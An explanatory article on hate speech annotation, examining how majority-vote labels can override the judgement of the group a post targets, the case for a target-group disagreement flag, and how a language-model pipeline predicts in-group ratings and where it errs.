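# Flagging hate speech labels where the target group disagrees with the majority of annotators

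## Hate speech labels, majority votes and the target-group flag

Hate speech detection is the task of automatically identifying posts that attack people for belonging to a group. Platforms use software for this because their users write more than any staff could read. The software is usually a classifier, a program that learns from thousands of example posts already labeled, for instance, as "hateful" or "not hateful". The labels come from annotators (or raters), people whom researchers and companies recruit, and usually pay, to read and judge posts.

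Annotators often disagree. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) collected five ratings for each of 107,620 online comments, and the raters disagreed to some extent on 85% of them. Even among comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", all five raters agreed on only 28%. Most datasets still reduce the ratings to one majority label per post by taking a vote or an average. This does little damage if the dissenters were not paying attention, but it matters more if they were the people the post is about.

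In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) suggest that when the target group's rating of a post differs from the majority's, a detection system should mark the post as potentially mislabelled (a target-group flag) or route it to a human moderator. The target group is the demographic group that the post demeans, stereotypes or attacks, or that readers may take it to attack. An annotator who belongs to that group is an in-group annotator.

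### From five ratings to one label

Anyone building a labelled dataset has to decide how many people should rate each post. Kumar and colleagues used a five-point scale and chose five raters per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. After two ratings, 37% of the comments had come within 10% of their final average. After five ratings, 78% had, and each further rating added little for its cost. Five raters are therefore roughly enough to get a stable average from a crowd, but this calculation doesn't take into account who the raters are.

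In an invented example, five annotators rate a joke about gay people on a scale from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). They give it 0, 0, 1, 0 and 3, and the 3 comes from the only gay annotator. The mean is 0.8, which is below 1, the lowest rating that indicates any offence. If ratings of 2 and above count as votes for "offensive", the joke gets only one such vote out of five. Either way, the majority label is "not offensive".

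A developer then trains the classifier to match the labels across the dataset as closely as possible, without using the five ratings again. This gives the classifier one more example of a joke about gay people labeled acceptable, so it will tend to score similar jokes the same way.

Kumar and colleagues considered taking the highest of the five ratings, which would give the joke a 3. They chose the median, which gives it a 0, because the highest rating often came from a single outlier. The median is a sensible guard against careless clicking, but in this example the outlier is the only one of the five annotators the joke is about.

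In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 48 use a simple majority rule. Another 27 use additional annotators, eight use meetings to settle disagreements, and nine discard the posts on which annotators disagree. Discarding the joke would keep a doubtful label out of the training data, but it would also leave the classifier without examples of the kind of post for which it most needs them.

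Some annotation now starts with a label proposed by a model instead of independent human ratings. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, describes a shift towards having people check these labels. Checkers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more work. When only one person checks a label, there is no set of five ratings in which to find a dissenter.

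### Why small groups vanish from labels

Suppose a share p of the annotator pool belongs to the target group, and each post goes to five annotators drawn at random. The chance that none of the five belongs to the group is (1 − p)^5, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^5. Members of the group can decide a vote on their own only if they are at least three of the five, and the chance of that is the sum of the binomial probabilities for three, four and five.

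Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, give two US population shares that serve as values of p: 13.4% for African Americans and 4.5% for LGBTQ people. The second figure is out of date, as Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.* estimates the share at 9% of adults for 2025.

| Group's share of the pool | At least one of five | Exactly one of five | Three or more of five |
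|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 21% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 9% | 38% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 13.4% | 51% | 38% | 2% |

For a group of 13.4%, about half of all posts get no in-group rating, and the group has enough annotators to decide the majority vote on one post in fifty. When a post does get an in-group rating, it usually gets only one, so "the target group's rating" is often one person's opinion.

Real annotator pools may not match the population. In the pool that Kumar and colleagues recruited, 16% identified as LGBTQ+, which raises the chance that a group of five annotators includes at least one LGBTQ+ person to 58%, but the chance of an LGBTQ+ majority to only 3%. The same pool was 29% racial or ethnic minority, but that figure overstates how well the dataset represents each minority, because a post about one minority needs annotators from that minority. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) objects on similar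 grounds to studies that treat all non-white annotators as one in-group, as though all people of colour experienced hate in the same way.

Averaging the ratings instead of voting gives the target group a little weight. Over many random draws, the mean rating is the other annotators' mean plus the group's share, p, times the gap between the group's mean and theirs. In the joke example, the others average 0.25 and the gap is 2.75. If those figures held for both groups at large, a share of 13.4% would raise the expected mean to about 0.62, and a share of 4.5% would raise it to about 0.37.

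Hiring more people from the same pool does not fix this. With 50 annotators per post, a group that makes up 4.5% of the pool has a 90% chance of having at least one member among them, and practically no chance of a majority. Xu and Jurgens (2026) make a related point in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, where they write that majority voting breaks down on tasks where non-experts may outnumber the true experts. Voting cancels out mistakes that annotators make independently, but if four annotators outside the group all miss the same allusion, forty more will probably miss it too.

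Evidence of this effect in finished labels is weaker than the arithmetic might suggest. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how closely each annotator's labels matched the majority's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), and the annotators were judging whether a text was positive or negative in tone, not whether it was hate speech.

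Most hate speech datasets do not allow even this test. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of their 135 datasets come with no information about the annotators, and that only six mention sexual orientation. For the other 129, nobody could tell from the published description whether a given label came from a gay annotator.

### The flag and its two directions

A target-group flag marks a post when the mean rating of the in-group annotators differs from the mean rating of the other annotators, in either direction, by at least a chosen number of points. For the joke, the difference is 3 − 0.25 = 2.75. The second mean excludes the in-group rating because including it would pull that mean towards 3 and shrink the difference to 2.2.

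Choosing the threshold means judging how many false alarms are tolerable. Goyal and colleagues used a four-point scale with five raters on each side, and treated a gap of one point or more as high disagreement. A one-point threshold flags the joke, but a three-point threshold does not.

The rule depends on who gave each rating as well as how far apart the ratings are. If the same five ratings are rearranged so that the gay annotator gives one of the zeros and somebody else gives the 3, the others average 1 and the gap is −1. An overall-disagreement flag, which marks posts with widely split ratings regardless of who gave them, gives the same result for both arrangements.

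Many posts have no ratings from annotators in the target group, so flagging disagreement with the majority requires predicting how that group would rate them. Fleisig and colleagues built a model that predicts which group a text targets and then what ratings its members would give.

The gap is positive when the group sees harm that the majority misses, and negative when the group accepts speech that the majority calls offensive. Goyal and colleagues found both when they had separate pools of African American, LGBTQ and other raters judge the same news comments. One commenter remarked, with heavy innuendo, that a story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white. All of the African American raters called this toxic, and none of the comparison raters did. Another wrote, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four in five of the comparison raters called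 that toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did. These comments come from the hundred with the widest gaps, so they don't show how common either kind of gap is.

Listening to the target group can also mean leaving more posts up, such as sarcasm at a bigot's expense or a slur that members of the group have reclaimed. This second direction is easy to forget because "listening to the target group" sounds like a policy of removing more. Members of the group may also disagree with each other about such posts. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* expected low agreement within targeted communities on posts containing slurs.

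Goyal and colleagues call the two cases "false negatives" and "false positives". These terms imply that the group is right and the majority wrong, but the flag shows only that the two disagree.

### What "mislabelled" can mean

To call the joke "potentially mislabelled" is to make one of three different claims, and the same 3 can support any of them.

The label may be wrong under the written policy. Annotators in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) applied a platform's own definitions, which classed content as hate if it directly attacked a protected group or promoted violence against it, and abuse aimed at anyone else as merely offensive. In this approach, called prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a rule instead of giving their own opinion, so a label can be plainly mistaken. If the joke depends on a word that the gay annotator recognises as a slur and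 the other four take for harmless slang, those four have misapplied the rule because they didn't know what the word meant. The in-group rating matters here because of what the annotator knows, which a well-informed outsider could also have known.

The label may instead be wrong about harm to the people targeted. Suppose the joke contains no hidden slur and breaks no rule, but gay readers generally find it degrading. If the label is meant to record whether the joke hurts them, it is false however many outsiders endorse it. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, which is whether it is correct. Annotators can agree while sharing a misreading. The four low ratings look reliable, but they come from outsiders and are indirect evidence of how the joke affects gay readers.

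If gay readers are themselves divided over a post, "offensive" is no truer than "not offensive", and the mistake is to present a contested judgement as settled. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied this problem in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts.

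Carelessness does not seem to explain all of the disagreement. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs where one annotator chose "hate speech" and the other "offensive", 58% had highlighted largely the same words, so they apparently read the post the same way but had different thresholds for hate speech. A classifier that Muhumuza and colleagues trained on the majority labels still had an average confidence of 0.71 out of 1 when it misclassified these borderline posts. The dataset has three annotators per post and no record of who they were, so it cannot show whether group membership explains the disagreement.

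### What to do with a flagged post

The remedy depends on which of these faults is present. Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems in general to error, ambiguity, impossible tasks, subjectivity and annotator identity, and argue that problems that look alike in the results often need different fixes.

The most direct response is to change the label to match the target group's view. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of how software detects emotion in African American English, used only in-group annotators' votes to set all its reference labels. This suits labels meant to record how a community understands its own speech. For the joke, though, it would replace four people's judgement with one person's, which may be unreliable.

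Collecting more ratings deals with that worry. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using predictions to find posts where more data from a particular community would help. If four more gay annotators rate the joke 3, 2, 4 and 3, the in-group mean stays at 3 and the case for relabelling is much stronger. If they give 0, 0, 1 and 0, the in-group mean drops to 0.8 and the gap falls to 0.55, below the threshold for a one-point flag. If they split evenly between 0 and 4, the group itself is divided on the post, and a single label of either kind would hide that.

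In expert review, a person with policy training, knowledge of the community, or both makes the decision. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a domain expert relabelled 120 items from a TikTok dataset on hostility to immigrants without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of the items and with a language model's labels on 75.8%. The sample covered the dataset in general, so the expert might well disagree with the crowd more often on flagged posts.

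The outcome of an expert review depends heavily on who counts as an expert. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that the "expert" who settles disputes in smaller datasets is often one of the study's authors, and Munir and colleagues found that dataset builders tend to favour formal credentials over lived experience. A reviewer who knew the policy by heart but had never come across the slur in the joke would probably confirm the majority's label.

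## The case for trusting the group a statement targets

In the invented example, four annotators saw nothing wrong with the joke about gay people, and the one gay annotator rated it 3 out of 4. Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the four. They argue that members of a group are usually well suited to judge whether a statement harms that group, because they would suffer the harm and because they probably have the most relevant experience of such harms. These are separate arguments, and they call for different responses to a flagged post.

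### A say for the people affected, and knowledge that others lack

The normative argument is about who ought to have a say. It needs a premise, the second one here, that Fleisig and colleagues leave unstated:

1. If a post demeans a group, members of that group bear most of the harm when it stays up.
2. People who bear most of the harm from a decision should have more say in it than their numbers alone would give them.
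3. A majority vote gives a small group almost no say.
4. So when the group dissents, the vote alone does not justify the label.

This argument would hold even if everyone understood the joke equally well. Its conclusion is only that the wrong people decided, and they may still have decided correctly.

The epistemic argument is about knowledge:

1. Whether a post demeans a group depends partly on facts, such as what a word means or what an allusion refers to.
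2. Members of the group are more likely than outsiders to know these facts.
3. When better-informed people disagree with less-informed people, that is evidence against the less-informed view.
4. So in-group dissent is evidence that the majority label is wrong.

Under the epistemic argument, the response to a flagged joke is to find out what the dissenter saw. If the gay annotator explains that a phrase in it is a slur, and a reviewer can confirm this, the label should change, even if other gay annotators missed the slur too. Under the normative argument, the dissenter doesn't have to explain the rating. The label should depend on how the group as a whole takes the joke, so the response is to collect more ratings from its members or let them decide.

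The two responses can conflict. Suppose a well-informed straight reviewer understands the joke and confirms that it is "not offensive". This addresses the concern about missing knowledge, but gay users still have had no say.

Both arguments are harder to apply when a post sets two groups against each other, for instance by saying that members of one group hurt members of another. Fleisig and colleagues list this as a limitation. Each group can then claim to be the one affected, and each knows things the other does not.

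Goyal and colleagues suggest that the people likely to be targeted should determine the "ground truth", meaning the labels that developers treat as correct. Fleisig and colleagues don't go that far.

### Where the epistemic argument came from

The idea that some annotators judge hate speech more accurately than others grew out of a handful of studies between 2016 and 2021. Waseem's early study, *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), compared how feminist and antiracist activists and amateurs recruited without selection criteria labelled tweets for racism and sexism. According to Goyal and colleagues, the amateurs were more likely to mislabel content as racist or sexist, contrary to what one would expect if activists took offence more easily.

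But "mislabel" implies that the activists' labels are correct, which is what the epistemic argument has to establish. The activists were also experts through commitment and practice, which is different from belonging to a demographic group. Goyal and colleagues use identity as a proxy for expertise partly because activists are hard to recruit in large numbers. They also cite a warning from Davidson and colleagues, who found that a classifier trained on expert labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of White-aligned ones.

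The clearest evidence that knowledge changes labels comes from a Chicago study, *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019). Four people labelled 1,851 tweets with images for aggression, loss and substance use. The tweets came from 173 users connected to a teenage gang member who had died in 2014. Two of the annotators were African American "domain experts", a community member and an outreach worker, whom a local violence prevention organisation had chosen for their knowledge of the area's language and gangs. The researchers deliberately gave them no definition of aggression. The other two were social work students, one African American and one White. Their training included a briefing on local gang rivalries, a week of observing twenty of the users, and 100 practice posts.

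The two domain experts labelled 13.4% and 20.3% of the tweets as aggressive, and the two students labelled 2.9% and 4.8%. When the two pairs disagreed about aggression, the experts saw it and the students did not in 95% of cases. Interviews with the experts partly explained this. "Throwing up" a gang's hand sign shows membership, while "throwing down" the same sign shows disrespect for that gang. Hand gestures appeared in 572 of the images and made conflict between experts and students much more likely, but they caused no extra conflict between the two students. Comparing the students' labels with each other would therefore not have suggested that they were missing something. Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-expert annotators would probably not have revealed it either.

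When the two pairs disagreed about substance use and the image showed a joint, the students had nearly always applied the label and the experts had not, so the experts were not simply quicker to see problems.

The study is limited evidence for a target-group flag. It concerns aggression within a community, whereas hate speech is usually an attack on one. One of the students was African American, yet both students labelled far fewer tweets aggressive than either expert did, so the relevant knowledge seems to have come more from living and working in that part of Chicago than from race. Knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been overly cautious, because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, and that the students may have played down aggression to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. The experts also disagreed with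 each other about aggression on 13% of the tweets, and more often when the picture included a hand gesture.

Patton and colleagues also tried something close to a flag, four years before Fleisig and colleagues proposed theirs. They trained a simple model to predict which tweets the students and experts would label differently, so that a project could send those tweets to experts. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that the two groups did label differently) and recall (the share of differently labeled tweets that the model flagged). After training on 50 tweets, the model scored about 0.55 using hand-tagged features of the images, against a baseline of about 0.25. A version that used only the words of the tweets did worst, which is discouraging for hate speech detection because often only the words are available.

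Outsiders can sometimes correct their reading of a text when they are given context they lacked. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that annotators were less likely to judge a text offensive when told that it was in African American English or that its author was probably Black. This fits the epistemic argument, though some annotators may only have become more careful about criticising a Black author.

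*Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language* (Larimore and colleagues, 2021) compared White and non-White raters of tweets. Goyal and colleagues call the dataset relatively small and report that the two groups differed especially on topics such as police brutality and antiracist politics. If experience of racism informs judgement, the groups should differ more on these topics. But these topics also divide people by party, so political differences explain the pattern about as well. The non-White raters were also a mixture of groups.

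The claim that majority labels fit some groups better than others rests largely on the small gap that Prabhakaran and colleagues found between White and Black annotators. Although they also had 27,665 posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, they made this comparison on labels for tone, because only the tone dataset recorded who its 1,481 annotators were. Political moderates and liberals were almost as far apart, but that difference was not statistically significant. At most, these figures are evidence of who gets outvoted, and the epistemic argument also needs evidence of who is right.

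### What standpoint theory adds

Philosophers debated a version of the epistemic argument long before hate speech datasets existed. Standpoint theory began with Marx's claim that workers are better placed than factory owners to see how the owners exploit them, and feminist thinkers extended it to women in the 1970s. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, describes its central idea as an "inversion thesis", which holds that people at the bottom of a social order may know some things better than those above them because of what they typically experience. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, give the example of someone who wants to know whether an organisation is racist. That person does better to ask its members of colour, because they are more likely to have experienced racism there.

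Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, explains why consulting more people may not help. When different researchers repeat an experiment, they tend to expose the biases they don't share. But if they all make the same assumption, repeating the experiment won't remove it, and scientific method has no procedure even for identifying it. The two students in Chicago shared an assumption of this kind about the hand signs.

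None of this makes a single in-group rating authoritative. Harding argues that marginalised lives provide "the scientific problems and the research agendas—not the solutions", and that starting from them is necessary but not sufficient for objectivity. She also holds that communities produce knowledge more than individuals do, and points out that Hegel was not a slave, yet argued that slavery is better understood from the slave's side. An outsider can therefore learn to see what an insider sees.

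Some critics think standpoint theorists believe that belonging to an oppressed group automatically gives a person knowledge. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, calls this a persistent misunderstanding. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, defends the view that people achieve a standpoint by struggling against the dominant ideology, and that its purpose is to interpret marginalised people's beliefs critically, since ideology can distort those too. On this view, Waseem's activists come closer to having a standpoint than a gay crowdworker who happened to be assigned the joke. The crowdworker's social position still makes certain things easier to notice, which Tilton and Toole count as a real but smaller advantage.

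The advantage also depends on the subject. Wylie argues in *Feminist Philosophy of Science* that social position affects what people know about particular problems or domains. Being gay may help someone judge a joke about gay people but not a post about Roma.

Harding also rejects relativism, including the idea that each side's claims are valid for that side. On her view, if the gay annotator has spotted a slur, the other four are mistaken. Standpoint theory therefore only partly supports perspectivism, the view that differing labels on a subjective task can each be valid and that datasets should keep them all.

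### From "better placed" to "the majority is wrong"

Even if in-group annotators are better judges, the majority may still be right about the joke. Suppose the gay annotator judges 80% of posts correctly and each of the other four judges 70% correctly. Suppose also that the joke was as likely to be offensive as not before anyone rated it. The gay annotator's rating multiplies the odds that the joke is offensive by 80/20, or 4. Each of the other ratings divides those odds by 70/30, or about 2.3.

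If the other four annotators make their mistakes independently, their ratings divide the odds that the joke is offensive by about 30. The label "not offensive" then has an 88% chance of being right, and the gay annotator would need to be right about 97% of the time to make the odds even. If instead all four catch the allusion or all four miss it, their ratings give no more information than one, and the odds are 4 to 2.3 that the joke is offensive.

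| Assumption | Chance that "not offensive" is wrong |
|---|---|
| The four outsiders err independently | 12% |
| The four share a blind spot | 63% |
| Shared blind spot, and the gay annotator answers at random on a quarter of posts | 53% |
| Shared blind spot, and the gay annotator also calls 60% of harmless posts offensive | 36% |

So even if the target group is better placed to judge a statement, concluding that the majority is wrong depends on outsiders tending to miss the same facts and on the dissent coming from knowledge. The hand signs in Chicago are good evidence that outsiders can miss the same facts. But Fleisig and colleagues say that "only some disagreement" comes from annotators who are better informed or have a key stake in the matter. They mention political background as another source, and inattention and personal sensitivity are obvious candidates too.

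Inattention is the easiest to check, because a second in-group annotator is unlikely to make the same slip on the same post. A single rating can't rule it out, whoever gave it. Even the Chicago experts, whom the researchers had chosen carefully, admitted in interviews that they had sometimes selected the wrong label by accident.

Politics and general attitudes are harder to separate from group knowledge. In Fleisig and colleagues' model, an annotator's opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem predicted ratings about as well as race did. PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong?* reports a study in which people of different races tended to agree that more aggressive tweets were more racist, and individual characteristics partly explained the disagreements. An in-group annotator who gives the joke a 3 may therefore be expressing a view about online speech in general that many people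 outside the group share.

Members of a target group don't consistently give higher toxicity ratings than outsiders, which they would if sensitivity were the main cause of the disagreement. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders gave lower ratings than insiders to content about Asians, but higher ones to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. The paper suggests this is because American outsiders have become so alert to harm against the latter groups that they overestimate it. Sensitivity could still explain many individual ratings.

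One way to tell the difference is to ask annotators for their reasons. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) has them write at least 50 words about each post and rate how relevant their own identity or experience felt. A written reason at least gives a reviewer something to check. The posts contain no slurs or open calls for harm and can pass for policy concern or cultural commentary. The researchers chose posts that someone with experience of the targeted group would plausibly interpret differently, and "not merely more sensitively". Because they picked posts on which background was most likely to matter, the study can't show how often in-group dissent in ordinary data comes from a different interpretation.

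The normative argument is less vulnerable to this objection. Even if gay readers find the joke degrading because a lifetime of such jokes has made them sensitive, it still hurts them, and that gives them a claim to be heard. Neither argument supports trusting a label that an annotator clicked by mistake.

### Starting an inquiry

Fleisig and colleagues could reply that the flag was not meant to settle the label. They call flagged posts only "potentially" mislabelled, and they describe the target group's predicted ratings as a source of information for whoever decides. They also warn against tokenism and attributing one opinion to a whole group, and they want the model to help recruit more diverse annotators without replacing them.

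Tilton and Toole make the same distinction in philosophy. They define deferring to someone as adopting that person's judgement and asking no further questions. They discuss a case in which a non-binary person says that putting mermaids and aliens on the signs for all-gender toilets is harmful. The philosophers Pearlman and Williams hold that a listener who isn't non-binary should accept this even without being given a reason. Tilton and Toole object that a listener who accepted it this way could not explain the judgement to others or recognise a similar harm elsewhere. They would instead give the testimony "special weight" and let it prompt an inquiry.

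Automatically changing the joke's label to "offensive" would be this kind of deference. The developer would have one corrected example but wouldn't know what was wrong with it, so the next batch of annotators would make the same mistake. In Chicago, the researchers used what they learned from the domain experts to train the students.

Tilton and Toole, drawing on the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, add that deference amplifies the group members who already have a place in the discussion, and these tend to be the group's most advantaged. The same problem applies to annotator pools. Fleisig and colleagues note that in countries where a group faces serious persecution, its members may not be safe identifying themselves and rating posts. The people with the most relevant experience would then be missing from the in-group ratings.

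A flag that only starts an inquiry needs less evidence to justify it, because it can be useful even when the majority is probably right. The figures below assume that the four outsiders err independently, which is the least favourable of the assumptions about blind spots. If all five annotators had called the joke harmless, the chance of a wrong label would be under 1%. One outsider's dissent would raise it to about 4%, and the gay annotator's dissent raises it to 12%. That may well justify a second look, but reviewers would confirm about seven flagged labels for every one they changed.

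## How a model predicts the target group's ratings

When a post has no in-group rating, Fleisig and colleagues predict one with two language models. One identifies the group the post targets. The other predicts how a particular person would rate the post, given that person's background and opinions.

The researchers trained the two models separately because they knew of no single dataset that recorded annotators' backgrounds, their individual ratings and the target of each post. They took the ratings from one dataset and the targets from another. Several of the system's weaknesses come from the contents of these datasets.

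### Ratings from one dataset, targets from another

The ratings come from Kumar and colleagues, who gathered comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan between December 2019 and August 2020. They recruited 17,280 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each a dollar to rate twenty comments. The same five people rated all twenty comments in a set, so if none of the five was gay, none of those comments has a rating from a gay annotator.

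Kumar and colleagues scored about 549,000 comments with Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and took more from the score ranges where a pilot study had found the most disagreement. Half of the final dataset scored between 0.5 and 0.8 out of 1. This sampling gives a model plenty of disagreement to learn from, but the comments are not typical of what people post, so the model's error may be different on an ordinary feed.

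Participants rated how toxic they personally found each comment, from "not at all" (0) to "extremely" (4). The researchers chose the word "toxic" because people in another pilot understood it more broadly than "hateful" or "offensive". A model that learns from these answers predicts personal reactions, including reactions to swearing and insults, rather than whether a comment breaks a platform's rule on hate speech.

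The participants also answered questions about their age, race, gender, sexual orientation, education, politics, parenthood and experience of toxic content. They were asked how important religion is to them but not which religion they follow, and there were no questions about disability or nationality.

Some of these answers are associated with higher toxicity ratings. Holding other traits constant, the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for other participants. They were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. The figure for racial and ethnic minorities was only 1.13. These are averages over all comments, regardless of target, so they don't measure how much a target group differs from other raters on comments about itself.

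The targets come from the dataset in *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), which has 44,671 posts from sources such as offensive joke forums, white supremacist sites and older collections of abusive tweets. Three annotators read each post. Those who thought it might offend someone then said whether it referred to a group and, if so, which one. They could write in their own answers, which produced 1,414 different groups. Annotators named exactly the same group only 80% of the time.

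Annotators who saw nothing offensive in a post were not asked the question about groups, and 82% of the annotators were White. If all three annotators of a post missed an allusion, the dataset lists no target for that post, and a model trained on it will tend to find no target in similar posts. Some of the system's training data may therefore reflect the same majority blind spots that the system is meant to find.

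### From a post to a predicted rating

The rating model is a version of RoBERTa, a language model that is very small by current standards (123 million parameters). It takes a description of a person's survey answers, a description of their demographics, and the comment, and predicts that person's rating between 0 and 4. For the gay annotator in the joke example, the demographic description might describe a gay white man aged 25 to 34 who has a bachelor's degree, is politically liberal and thinks religion is not important.

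During training, each person's rating is a separate example. The joke would appear five times, each time with a description of a different rater and that person's rating (0, 0, 1, 0 and 3). A conventional classifier would be trained on it once, with the average rating of 0.8. Training penalises the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, which pushes the model towards predicting the average rating that people with similar descriptions give to similar comments.

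Fleisig and colleagues write the descriptions as sentences rather than numerical codes so that the model can use associations it learned from ordinary text before training on any ratings. This may help with small groups that supply few ratings. It could also introduce stereotypes about how members of a group react, but they don't test for this.

The system finds the target group and its members in four steps:

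1. A version of GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, takes the post and generates a list of groups, such as "gay men, lesbians". The researchers trained it on Social Bias Frames. It writes free text because a fixed menu would leave out most of the many small groups that people attack.
2. A lookup table converts variants to one standard name. "Latinx folks" and "Hispanic people" both become "Hispanic".
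3. A text search looks for the standard names in the annotators' demographic descriptions. Anyone who matches at least one name counts as a member of the target group.
4. The rating model predicts a rating for each matching annotator.

To flag a label, a developer would use the average of these predictions in place of the in-group annotators' mean. Fleisig and colleagues don't choose or test a threshold for the flag.

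### How close the predictions come

Fleisig and colleagues trained the rating model on 97,620 of the comments and tested it on 5,000 others. They report mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual ratings in points on the scale. The baseline uses only the text, so it predicts the same rating for every reader. The best version also uses the survey answers and demographics.

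| Error in predicting | All annotators: text only | All annotators: text and descriptions | Target group: text only | Target group: text and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Average rating | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Variance of the ratings | 1.16 | 0.78 | 1.69 | 1.22 |

Information about an annotator clearly helps the model predict their rating. Demographics or survey answers alone reduce the error to 0.79 of a point. With both, the typical prediction is still off by 0.69 of a point, on a scale where most ratings are near the bottom.

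The model's error is higher for the target group's average rating (0.59) than for the average of all annotators (0.41). This is probably partly because the group's "average" is often a single rating, whereas accidents such as misclicks partly cancel out in a mean of five ratings.

The variance matters because a group can be divided about a post. Fleisig and colleagues take the drop in error from 1.69 to 1.22 as a sign that the model captures differences of opinion inside the target group. But an error of 1.22 is still large compared with the median variance of 0.8 that Kumar and colleagues found across all comments. The method also can't capture disagreement between two gay annotators with identical descriptions, because it always predicts the same rating for both.

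The model may have learned the habits of particular annotators from their descriptions, for instance that one woman with a certain combination of survey answers rates everything harshly. Fleisig and colleagues found that fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of survey answers and demographics belonged to more than one annotator, so a full description comes close to identifying a person. They also split the data by comment, so most people whose ratings appear in the test set probably have other ratings in the training set.

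However, the error rose from 0.69 to 0.74 when the researchers added a code for each combination. If the model succeeded by recognising individuals, a code should have made that easier. They attribute the rise to language models making poor use of codes that have no meaning as words. If so, the result doesn't settle whether the model recognises individuals. Recognising annotators is harmless if the system only predicts for people in the pool, but 0.73 may be too optimistic if a developer wants to know what gay readers in general would think.

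The errors by demographic group are also inconclusive. The appendix gives an error of 0.37 for conservatives, 0.83 for independents and 1.24 for liberals. These are hard to reconcile with the overall error of 0.69, because weighting them by the three groups' shares of Kumar and colleagues' participants gives about 0.87. They may come from a different mix of ratings, or one of them may be a mistake. Among the non-political groups, errors range only from 0.63 for nonbinary annotators to 0.73 for transgender annotators.

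### One joke through the whole chain

Suppose a developer hides the gay annotator's 3 and uses the system to recover it. The other four ratings average 0.25.

The first possible error is in the list of groups. GPT-2 will probably name the right group if the joke contains the word "gay". If the joke depends on an allusion, GPT-2 may name no group, in which case the method makes no in-group prediction and can't flag the label. Sap and colleagues' own GPT-2 model listed no target for a post that annotators said targeted women. The post's author said that all-female casts bothered them, and that they had never noticed the hundreds of films with no female characters.

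To measure such errors, Fleisig and colleagues labelled the targets of 100 test comments by hand. The model's list of target groups was exactly right for 58 comments and at least partly right for 81. Because the sample was small, the true rate of exact matches could plausibly be from 48% to 67%. Race accounted for 33% of the groups the model missed and religion for 23%.

The system can fail to flag a joke when GPT-2's list of target groups is only partly correct. Suppose GPT-2 answers "gay men, women", and two of the annotators who gave the joke a 0 are straight women. The system now counts three people as the target group, with an average rating of (3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1. The other two annotators average 0.5. Even if the rating model predicts every rating perfectly, the gap between the two averages falls from 2.75 to 0.5, and a one-point threshold no longer flags the joke.

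The next weak point is the search for matching annotators. It can work for the joke because Kumar and colleagues asked about sexual orientation. It can't find matches for a post about Muslims or Jews, because the descriptions mention only how important religion is to a person. This is a large gap, since Muslims and Jews are among the main targets in *Social Bias Frames*. The search also fails for disabled people and most nationalities. GPT-2 also produces "groups" such as "racist", "educated" and "non-violent", which no annotator's description is likely to contain. Fleisig and colleagues don't describe what a working system should do when nobody matches. Leaving the post unflagged would treat a lack of information as agreement between the target group and the majority.

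The last error is the rating model's own, which averages 0.73 for individual members of the target group. A prediction for the gay annotator might therefore be 2.27 instead of 3. The gap would still be about 2, large enough for the system to flag the post. But if he had rated the joke 1, the true gap would be 0.75. With a prediction 0.73 too high, the predicted gap would be 1.48, and the system would wrongly flag the post.

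A model will probably tend to underestimate unusually high ratings and overestimate unusually low ones, because training rewards predictions close to the average for similar people and similar comments. It would therefore be least accurate when the target group strongly disagrees with the majority, which is when the flag is most needed.

### Which questions about annotators help

Asking annotators about their sexual orientation or gender identity can deter them or put them at risk, so Fleisig and colleagues tested how much of this information the model needs. They trained eleven models, each using one piece of information about the annotator. The most useful piece was whether the annotator thinks toxic comments are a problem (an error of 0.87), followed by race (0.88).

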